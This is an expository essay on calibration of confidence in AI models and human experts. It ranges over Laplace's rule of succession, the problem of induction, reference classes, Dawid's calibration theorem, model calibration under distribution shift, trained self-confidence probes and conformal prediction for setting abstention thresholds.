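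The results also don't show that radiologists in general know their limits. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals interpreted X-rays. They were right only about 37% of the time on the hard cases, but their confidence stayed very high. Eyal Bercovich, one of the researchers, attributes this to a general human limitation rather than a lack of professionalism. Both results come from hard cases, so the hard-easy effect makes them more difficult to interpret.

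### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The company asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence and reasoning. It also lists standards of good professional work, including being honest about one's confidence in one's conclusions and knowing the limits of one's expertise. The first of these requires calibration, and the second is close to what Whitcomb and colleagues mean by humility.

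OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document that the company has revised several times since 2024, puts more weight on consequences. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranks outcomes in the order given earlier, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one.

A model can use a ranking of outcomes to decide when to hedge only if someone assigns a value to each outcome. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 without a hedge and 0.8 with one, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −1 with a hedge and −3 without one. A hedged answer with probability p of being right is then worth 0.8p − (1 − p), which is better than no answer when p is above 56%. Dropping the hedge gains 0.2 if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so it is better only when p is above 91%. The model should therefore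 decline below 56%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer flatly above that. Both thresholds depend on the stakes. For a drug dose, a confident error might be worth −100 instead of −3, which would raise the upper threshold to 99.8%.

Neither document sets a target for calibration error, so an outsider can't say what gap between confidence and accuracy would be too large.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

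Even a model that follows these rules perfectly has to convey its confidence in words, which readers may misunderstand. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities. With the model's usual explanations, people were more confident in the answers than the model was, and their judgments were worse than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

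The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for low values, people's estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities already contained this information, but the default explanations did not convey it.

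*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that recent models translate between expressions such as "probably" and percentages much as people do on average, so understanding these phrases doesn't seem to be the models' main obstacle to conveying uncertainty. Readers also bring their own expectations. Cash and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response.

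A persuasive explanation can mislead even doctors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Better explanations from a language model made readers more likely to accept its correct suggestions, but could also lead them to rely on incorrect ones. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions. The team concluded that expertise may protect readers against explanations that are persuasive but wrong, but most people who ask a chatbot about their own X-ray lack that expertise.

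## How much does a record of right answers prove about a new kind of question?

A patient who can't judge a chatbot's explanation of an X-ray may fall back on its record. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions and got all of them right. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident an observer should be of another success after a record like this. His *rule of succession* gives the probability of success after s successes in n attempts as

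(s + 1)/(n + 2).

For 1,000 right answers in 1,000, the formula gives 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. It works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the record began. With no record it gives 1/2, and after one right answer it gives 2/3.

A perfect record is much weaker evidence about a long run of future answers. If the next answer is right, the record becomes 1,001 out of 1,001, and the probability for the answer after that rises slightly, to 1,002/1,003. The probability that the next 1,000 answers are all right is therefore

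1,001/1,002 × 1,002/1,003 × … × 2,000/2,001 = 1,001/2,001 ≈ 0.50,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. For the next million answers, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. The record does make a high error rate unlikely, since there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%. But a system that makes one mistake in every 2,000 answers would still have a 61% chance of getting its first 1,000 right.

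### What the formula assumes

Laplace assumed a *uniform prior*, meaning that before the first answer, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After 1,000 right answers, other priors give almost the same probability that the next answer will be right, but very different probabilities that the next 1,000 will all be right.

| Assumption before the first answer | Next answer right | Next 1,000 all right |
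|---|---|---|
| Every success rate is equally likely | 99.90% | 50% |
| Rates near 0% and 100% are more likely | 99.95% | 71% |
| 10% chance of never making a mistake, otherwise every rate is equally likely | 99.999% | 99.6% |

The second row uses a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed. Jeffreys also defended setting aside some probability for a perfect success rate, as in the third row. Under a uniform prior, the probability that a scientific law holds without exception is zero, no matter how often people have confirmed it, and he thought scientists were right to be more confident than that. The first two rows are more reasonable for a chatbot, because nobody expects it to be perfect.

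The rule also requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the right and wrong answers does not affect the probability of the sequence. For example, a sequence of ten answers with one error is equally likely whether the error comes first or last. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that someone who regards an endless series of answers as exchangeable must treat them as independent, with the same unknown chance of being right each time.

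Without exchangeability, the rule can give forecasts that look accurate overall but are wrong in every individual case. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), points out that this happens when each outcome depends on the one before. Suppose questions arrive in batches on one topic, so the system is right 90% of the time after a right answer but only 10% of the time after a wrong one. About half of all answers will be right, and the rule's forecasts will settle near 50%, so they will be calibrated. But they will be far too low for questions that come straight after a right answer, since the system gets 90% of those right.

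Laplace applied the rule of succession to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Knowledge of the cause can also count against a record. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that a farmer feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. By the rule, the chicken should be most confident of being fed on its last morning, but the farmer would not use the rule because he knows why he feeds it.

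### Which questions does the record cover?

Any use of a record assumes that the future will resemble the past in some way. David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) what could justify that assumption. A strict proof can't, because the future could be different without contradiction. An argument from experience, such as that the assumption has worked so far, already relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* stresses that Hume did not deny that people reason this way.

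Hans Reichenbach replied that relying on past frequencies is the best policy even if nobody can prove that it will succeed. If the share of right answers settles on a value in the long run, a person who keeps adjusting her estimate to match the observed share will eventually find that value. If the share never settles, there is no value for any method to find. But many other rules have the same guarantee. A rule that adds 50 points to the observed share today, and less each day until it adds nothing, will also find the right value eventually, but it gives a very different estimate for the next answer. P. F. Strawson argued instead that asking whether it is reasonable to learn from experience is like asking whether the law is legal, since doing so is part of what "reasonable" means. Even if he is right, an observer still has to decide which past patterns to expect to continue.

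Nelson Goodman showed how difficult that decision is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word *grue* for things that are either examined before a certain future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If only the number of cases mattered, these emeralds would support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

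Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word suspect, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and the opposite word "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". He proposed that people prefer words that have served well in past predictions, as "green" has. W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that green things really are more alike than grue things, and that evolution has given people a fairly good sense of such likeness. Both solutions favour "green", but they rely on past experience of which groupings work, so they don't answer Hume.

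Rival descriptions of a record can be much more plausible than one that predicts blue emeralds. Suppose the answers to all 1,000 questions appeared in the system's training text. The record then fits "this system gets questions right" and "this system gets questions right when the answer was in its training text" equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about questions whose answers were not in that text, and Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays is a reason to take the second description seriously. Testing the system on a few dozen such questions might help decide between the two, while another 1,000 questions like the first set would not.

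#### Choosing among several records

An observer may also have to choose among several records that apply to the same question. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a child's dose of a recently approved drug. The chatbot has been right on 97% of questions about doses, 88% of questions about children and 60% of questions about new drugs, but nobody has checked its answers to questions that combine all three. John Venn described the difficulty of choosing among such records in 1866, and philosophers now call it the *reference class problem*.

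Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable figures. In the nurse's case, none of the three classes lies inside another, and the class that fits her question exactly has no marked answers. Treating the probability as a degree of belief doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that some version of this problem arises on every major interpretation of probability. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that a doctor who calls the figure a degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

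Someone who makes many predictions has a more practical reply. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) proposed *multicalibration*, which requires a model's probabilities to be accurate within each of many overlapping groups, and not only on average. Disagreements between models can then help find errors. If one model gives 90% and another gives 60% on the same 1,000 questions, marking the answers will show that at least one model is wrong. If 750 answers are right, both are off by 15 percentage points, and their developers can move both figures to 75%. This makes it hard for two models to keep disagreeing widely while both fit all the evidence. But the method works only for groups with marked answers, so it can't help the nurse until someone has checked the chatbot on questions like hers.

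### Two estimates of 90%

Two observers can have the same confidence in a conclusion but very different amounts of evidence for it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the argument for it. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

The rule of succession gives a 90% chance that the next answer will be right for a system with 8 right answers in 8, and also for one with 899 right answers in 998. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate falls to about 82% for the first system but stays near 90% for the second.

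| Record | Estimate | After one more answer, wrong | After two more answers, both wrong | Wrong answers in a row that bring the estimate below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right in 8 | 90% | 82% | 75% | 2 |
| 899 right in 998 | 90% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 126 |

A single bet at fixed odds has the same expected value under either estimate. The weight of the evidence matters when an observer can collect more. A hospital that requires 80% could change its mind about the first system after two test questions, so testing is worthwhile. Two more questions about the second system would almost certainly not change the hospital's decision.

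Karl Popper used a similar case to object to treating probability as a measure of what the evidence supports. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 50%. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the figure is still 50%, as if the tosses were no evidence. Keynes's distinction can answer this objection, because the tosses have greatly increased the weight. Measuring the increase is harder. Keynes thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a measure. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a proposal by Henry Kyburg. Kyburg's system gives a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and a narrower range means more weight. In the coin example, the range might be from 0% to 100% at first and within a fraction of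 a point of 50% after the million tosses.

A new kind of question shows a problem with Keynes's definition of weight. If the observer with 998 marked answers learns that the next question is on a subject the system has never faced, that fact is relevant evidence, so by Keynes's definition it adds weight. Yet it also makes the observer's estimate much less stable, because the first few answers on the new subject could move it a long way. The amount of evidence and the stability of the estimate usually rise together, but when they don't, stability is what should matter to someone deciding whether to check.

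### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

An observer can't be more confident in a conclusion than her confidence in the reasoning behind it allows. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this to calculations of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

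P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same formula lowers very high probabilities, as Ord and colleagues note, so it applies to a perfect record. Let A now mean that the next question is of the same kind as the 1,000 that the system got right. If there is a 10% chance that it is of a new kind, and the system gets half of such questions right, the probability of a right answer is

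0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.949.

A million more right answers of the old kind would bring the 0.999 closer to 1, but the total could never pass 0.95. To reach 0.99, the observer would have to reduce the chance that the question is of a new kind to about 2%, or learn that the system does much better than 50% on new kinds.

Evidence from a different source can raise the probability that an answer is right when more successes can't. Suppose a reference book matches 90% of the system's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, on old and new kinds of question alike. If the book matches this answer, the probability rises from 94.9% to 99.4%. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same reason. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for giving three arguments against the fear that it might create a dangerous black hole.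 The first is that such a black hole would decay at once. The second is that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, which matters because only neutral ones created by cosmic rays could have passed harmlessly through the Earth. The third is that even a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

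#### How often does the reasoning fail?

Ord and colleagues look for rough evidence of how often arguments fail. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

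"Probing the Improbable" separates mistakes in a calculation from mistakes in the model and in the underlying theory. In 1954, the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, an AI system with a record of right answers can get a new kind of question wrong because the answer depends on something that never mattered in the earlier cases.

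These error rates make extremely small risk estimates hard to believe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. Nobody can be nearly that sure that a long calculation contains no mistakes. But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. An older accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety analysis, and their corrected risk estimate was lower than the original.

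The formula's main difficulty is its last part. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. The 50% success rate for new kinds of question is also a guess, as is the 10%. If the success rate on new kinds were 90%, the total would be 0.989 instead of 0.949. The formula shows that there is a ceiling, but how high it is depends on these guesses.

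### Can anyone dismiss any record?

A critic could use the same formula to discount every record, because every question is new in some respect, such as its date or perhaps its exact wording. Ord and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

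Anyone who doubts that a record of right answers applies to a new question should explain how the difference between that question and the earlier ones could lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model could be wrong about an event that happened after its training ended, because its training data can't cover the event. A question asked on a different day of the week also differs from the earlier ones, but that difference alone gives no reason to expect an error.

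The critic's discount can also be tested against results. A critic who assumes that each question has a 10% chance of being new, and that the system gets half of the new ones right, should expect about 51 errors in the next 1,000 answers. If the system makes only one error, the discount was far too large. The test works only if the critic decides which questions are new before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the critic could call a question new only after the system got it wrong, and the discount would fit any result without predicting it.

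A record of first encounters would be better evidence than either side's guesses. Suppose the system has met 20 subjects that were new to it and got the first question right in 17 of them. An observer who regards new subjects as exchangeable can apply the rule of succession, which gives a probability of 18/22, or 82%, that the system will get the first question right in the next one. Replacing the 50% with this figure raises the total from 0.949 to 0.981. The estimate has little weight because it rests on 20 cases rather than 1,000, and the next subject may differ from those 20 in some way that matters. But each further new subject would improve it, and experiments on unfamiliar questions can supply such cases.

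### Leaving room for error

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless it is logically true or false. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. In Lindley's example, a person might give the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, but not zero. If she gave it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change her mind.

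Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of the evidence. Suppose each new piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true. Six independent pieces will raise a probability of one in a million to about 50%, but they will leave a probability of zero unchanged. An observer who gives zero probability to the system always failing on some kind of question will therefore have to attribute every failure on such questions to bad luck.

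Cromwell's rule requires an observer to give some probability to a question being of a new kind, but it doesn't determine how much. Both 10% and one in a million satisfy it. If the system answers half of such questions correctly, the observer's confidence in an answer can't exceed 95% in the first case or 99.99995% in the second.

#### Why a forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid found that a person can follow all the laws of probability and still break Cromwell's rule about her own reliability. Like Kadane and Lichtenstein, he considered a forecaster who has consistent probabilities and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. She should therefore expect to be calibrated. Dawid calls her *coherent*, meaning that no combination of bets she considers fair would guarantee her a loss. His theorem covers any set of days chosen without using their outcomes, such as all days with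 a forecast of rain near 30%. She must assign a probability of 1 to her average forecast and the share of rainy days converging as the set grows.

Giving a forecast commits a forecaster to expecting that her errors will average out over many days. If she gives rain a 30% chance, she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will rain and her figure will be 70 points too low, and a 70% chance that it will stay dry and her figure will be 30 points too high. Weighted by their chances, the two errors cancel.

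The theorem holds whatever the weather does, because it describes only the forecaster's expectations. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects to be perfectly calibrated, but will probably turn out to be wrong within a week. So a forecaster's confidence in her own calibration is not evidence that she is calibrated.

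Long-run miscalibration is possible, yet a coherent forecaster has to give it a probability of zero. She also can't correct a forecast because of a bad record, even when that seems sensible. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when she said 30%. She knew about those days when she arrived at her next 30%, so lowering it to 20% would mean giving two different probabilities to one event on the same information. Cromwell's rule says not to give a probability of zero to anything possible. Dawid found the rule compelling, and its conflict with coherence made him less confident that coherence is the right standard in every case.

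Kadane was less troubled, because no human forecaster could have the complete set of probabilities that the theorem assumes. She would need to anticipate every future observation and scientific discovery and decide in advance how she would respond to each. He also objected that the theorem concerns an infinite sequence of forecasts, so no finite run of bad ones strictly contradicts it. Dawid replied that a long run of poor calibration would still have a probability close to zero by the forecaster's own figures. If someone has named that event in advance and it happens, she should doubt her figures. *On Individual Risk* (2014) similarly describes calibration as a minimal "sanity check", which can discredit a forecaster but does not show that she has any skill.

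Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no set of probabilities is calibrated in every possible world, a question Dawid had left open. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance of rain is 50 points higher, and when it is above 50%, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% then brings rain 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% brings it 20% of the time, and no forecast matches the true chance. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing partly at random between nearby figures. Their method guarantees calibration in the long run without any knowledge of the weather.

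Dawid thought the conflict was harmless for a statistical system that people build, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never regard it as infallible. They rely on it only while it seems to work, and correct or discard it when the outcomes show that it is miscalibrated. This only works if someone records the outcomes, and a new kind of question has no outcomes to record until the system has started answering it.

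## Does a model's calibration hold on questions unlike those it was tested on?

Developers calibrate a model's confidence on questions with known answers, but users then ask different ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained older kinds of neural network to classify ordinary photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased.

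The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images still helped on distorted ones, but the error was 18% or more on a quarter of the distorted versions. The temperature is a single constant, so it stays the same when the questions change. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 lowered the model's confidence from 83% to 58%, which matched how often it was right. If harder questions produce the same logits and the model is right on only 35% of them, the corrected figure is still 58%. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the entries in advertising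 data, temperature scaling slightly raised the median error, from 9.7% to 11.3%.

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its calibration held up best in most of the tests, probably because the networks agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement lowers the average confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they took about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

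In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a version of BERT trained to pick answers out of passages in a dataset called SQuAD. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset the model had never seen. The researchers measured how many questions the model could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right. Using its own probabilities to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48.2% of them. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have let it answer 74.9%.

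The model was more overconfident on the unfamiliar half of the questions, so it gave wrong answers from that half higher confidence than right answers from SQuAD. A higher threshold would have solved the problem if the model had been equally overconfident on every question.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier to predict the model's errors from seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Trained on SQuAD questions alone, the classifier raised coverage to 53.7%. When half of its training questions came from a third dataset that was not in the test, coverage rose to 56.1%. So examples of the model's errors on one unfamiliar kind of question helped a little with another kind. A lack of such examples may explain why Terven and colleagues' answer-checker, which was trained only on TriviaQA, failed on NQ-Open.

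### What a model learns when it learns to rate itself

Language models can be trained to estimate their own accuracy directly, and the estimates improve a great deal. To find out what models learn from this training, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. Accuracy here means the probability a model gives to the correct option, so a model that puts 70% on the correct letter has an accuracy of 70% on that question.

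The researchers kept whole topics out of training. The medical models, for example, trained on 18 subjects, such as surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on eyes, skin and physiology. The researchers also chose the topics so that the models were about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions. A difference in difficulty therefore can't easily explain a difference in the results.

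Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence percentages and their accuracy on the test topics was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Training may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also changed how they measured confidence. They asked the untrained models for a percentage but used a probe on the trained models' activations.

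A model's trained confidence could follow its accuracy or something that usually goes along with accuracy. The obvious candidate is output consistency, which Yax and colleagues define from the entropy H of the probabilities on the M options:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M.

The formula gives 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly across the options. The result doesn't depend on which option is correct.

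| Probabilities on four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 97% | 88% |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 1% | 88% |
| 25% on each | 25% | 0% |

The first two rows are the important ones. A confidence figure that follows accuracy will separate them, and one that follows consistency can't.

Two results for the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, show both kinds of confidence:

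| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model had learned to predict its accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic, but on medicine it had mostly learned to predict how firmly it would choose an option. Its confidence was about right on medical questions it reliably got right, but far too high on many where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions. A developer who saw only the correlation of 0.81 might well have missed these errors.

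The other models showed much the same pattern. In science and medicine, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, but in arithmetic it was on average 0.27 higher.

#### Near and far from the training questions

The arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the other tests were to theirs, though arithmetic might also be easier to judge. The models had trained on addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers and on harder multiplication, so a test of multiplication by a one-digit number was a much smaller step than going from pharmacology to eye disease.

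Yax and colleagues separated the two explanations by testing every trained model on all the question sets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic. The subject alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and a model needs training on similar questions to follow accuracy.

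They then measured how close each test question was to the training questions. A separate model converted each question into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings, and the researchers averaged the distance from each test question to its 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the model's confidence resembled consistency instead of accuracy, but the correlation was 0.49, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Arithmetic made up 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions, so part of the trend may come from differences between subjects.

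The two abilities also appeared at different times. Early in training, confidence began to follow consistency on both training and test topics. Later, on science and medicine, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this never spread to the test topics. The models first picked up a signal that works on any subject, then learned how they did on particular questions. More training of the same kind would make confidence follow accuracy more closely on the training questions, but not on other topics.

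The consistency result could be trivial, because the probe sat at the end of the network, just before the model computes the probabilities that define consistency, and might simply have read them off. To check, the researchers repeated everything with a probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine. Confidence mostly stopped following accuracy on arithmetic, and distance no longer made much difference (the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.07).

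#### Can a model detect its own firm mistakes?

Yax and colleagues compare consistency to a first-person view, in which the model reads its own state. They compare accuracy on familiar topics to a third-person view, in which the model has learned its track record as an outside observer might. They argue that a model has access only to what it absorbed from its training text, not to the truth. If it absorbed a false belief as firmly as a true one, it may be unable to tell the two apart from its own state.

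On distant topics, trained confidence therefore seems to provide roughly the same information as a batch of repeated answers while using much less compute, but it also seems to miss errors that the model makes every time.

They also suggest a limit in principle. A system with a fixed amount of memory can't store all its knowledge and a complete description of where that knowledge ends, since the description would have to cover itself too. I find this less convincing. A library can describe thousands of books it lacks in one line, such as "nothing on tropical medicine." A model could likewise contain a rough description of its weak subjects, which would already be useful to someone setting a threshold.

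The experiment was also limited to small models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which the researchers had compressed to fit on a single chip. The questions were all multiple choice, and the models answered without reasoning first. Writing out the steps might expose a contradiction between a model's high-confidence answer and something else it has learned, and a larger model might give fewer such answers. Neither possibility has been tested with this design.

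### Starting from doubt

Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem by showing a classifier some failures on unfamiliar questions. Jeonghwan Cheon, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, instead changed the very beginning of training. Their paper, "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", appeared online in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026.

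A network starts with random weights, so before it has seen any data, one that sorts images into ten classes can be right only about 10% of the time on a balanced set. Any confidence above 10% is therefore too high. According to NDTV, the KAIST team identified this random starting point as a possible basic cause of overconfidence. To correct it, they train the network briefly on random noise before giving it real data. Noise contains nothing to recognise, so the network can first learn what The Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* describes as a state of not knowing anything yet. The brain's spontaneous activity before birth inspired the method.

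After training on noise, the networks' confidence matched their accuracy better. Conventional networks tended to be confident and wrong on unfamiliar kinds of data, while those trained on noise lowered their confidence, The Asia Business Daily reports.

According to KAIST's release, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, the method is expected to apply to the starting weights of nearly all deep learning models, including generative ones. I would want to see that demonstrated for chatbots, because GPT-4 lost much of its calibration in post-training, long after the stage that this method changes. Random noise is also an extreme case of unfamiliar data. A question about a recently approved drug looks like thousands of other questions about drugs, so a network that has learned to give low confidence on noise may not recognize the question as unfamiliar.

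### Setting a threshold from past errors

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses a system's past errors to choose a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even when the system's confidence figures are badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has 99 questions with marked answers and wants no more than 5% of new questions to end with the system giving a nurse a wrong answer. It runs the system on the 99 questions and lists the wrong answers from the most confident to the least:

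97%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 85%, …

It then sets the threshold at the fifth figure, so the system answers only when its confidence is above 88% and otherwise abstains.

Adding the next question to the 99 old ones shows why this works. The system gives the nurse a wrong answer only if its confidence in that answer is above 88%, which would make it one of the five most confident wrong answers among all 100. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is no more likely than any other to be one of those five, so the chance is at most 5 in 100. In general, with n past questions and an acceptable rate α, the hospital sets the cutoff at the confidence of the kth most confident wrong answer, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

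The argument does not require that answers given with 88% confidence be right 88% of the time. If every confidence figure were ten points lower, the threshold would be ten points lower too, and the system would answer the same questions. But if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, confident wrong answers raise the threshold, and the system withholds more of its right answers. A system that gave every answer the same confidence, and had been wrong at least five times, would never answer.

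Researchers more often use conformal prediction to produce a *set* of answers, such as "Sugeno or Inose", that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. The same reasoning applies to these sets.

#### What the 5% refers to

The 5% in the hospital's guarantee is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose the system was above 88% confident on 50 of the 99 past questions. Four of those answers were wrong, so the error rate among the answers a nurse would have seen was 8%.

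Four errors in 50 answers could be good luck, so the true error rate, or selective risk, may be higher. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* gives an exact upper limit on it. If the true rate were 17.4%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer errors, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. With 40 errors in 500 answers, the upper limit would be about 10%.

In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin apply this bound to a task in which language models misquote verses of the Qur'an and sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. They combine seven sets of model outputs and abstain when the outputs disagree too much. They compare several thresholds, and one might look good by luck, so they make the bound stricter to account for the number tried. On the development data, the system abstained on 44% of the passages, and 94% of the remaining labels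 were right. The scores measure disagreement, so the system would not catch a misquotation that all seven sets share.

The 5% is an average over all the hospital's questions, and the second misreading is to apply it to each one. Suppose that 90% of the questions concern adults and 10% concern children, and that wrong answers reach the nurse on 3% of the adult questions and 23% of the children's. The average is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, so the guarantee holds, even though wrong answers reach a nurse on the children's ward at more than four times the average rate.

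The hospital could set a separate threshold for children. For a 5% limit, it would need at least 19 marked questions about children. With only 18, the rule gives k = 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, and because this is less than 1, the system would have to abstain every time. Dividing patients into smaller groups increases the number of marked questions the hospital needs. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

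### When the questions change

The proof works only if the new question was as likely to come last as any of the 99 old ones. That condition fails if the new question is about a drug approved last week. The model might give confident wrong answers to 4% of the old questions and 20% of questions about new drugs, and the calculation would not reveal the difference. Yax and colleagues' results suggest this is a realistic danger, because on distant topics a firm mistake and a firm right answer can get the same confidence.

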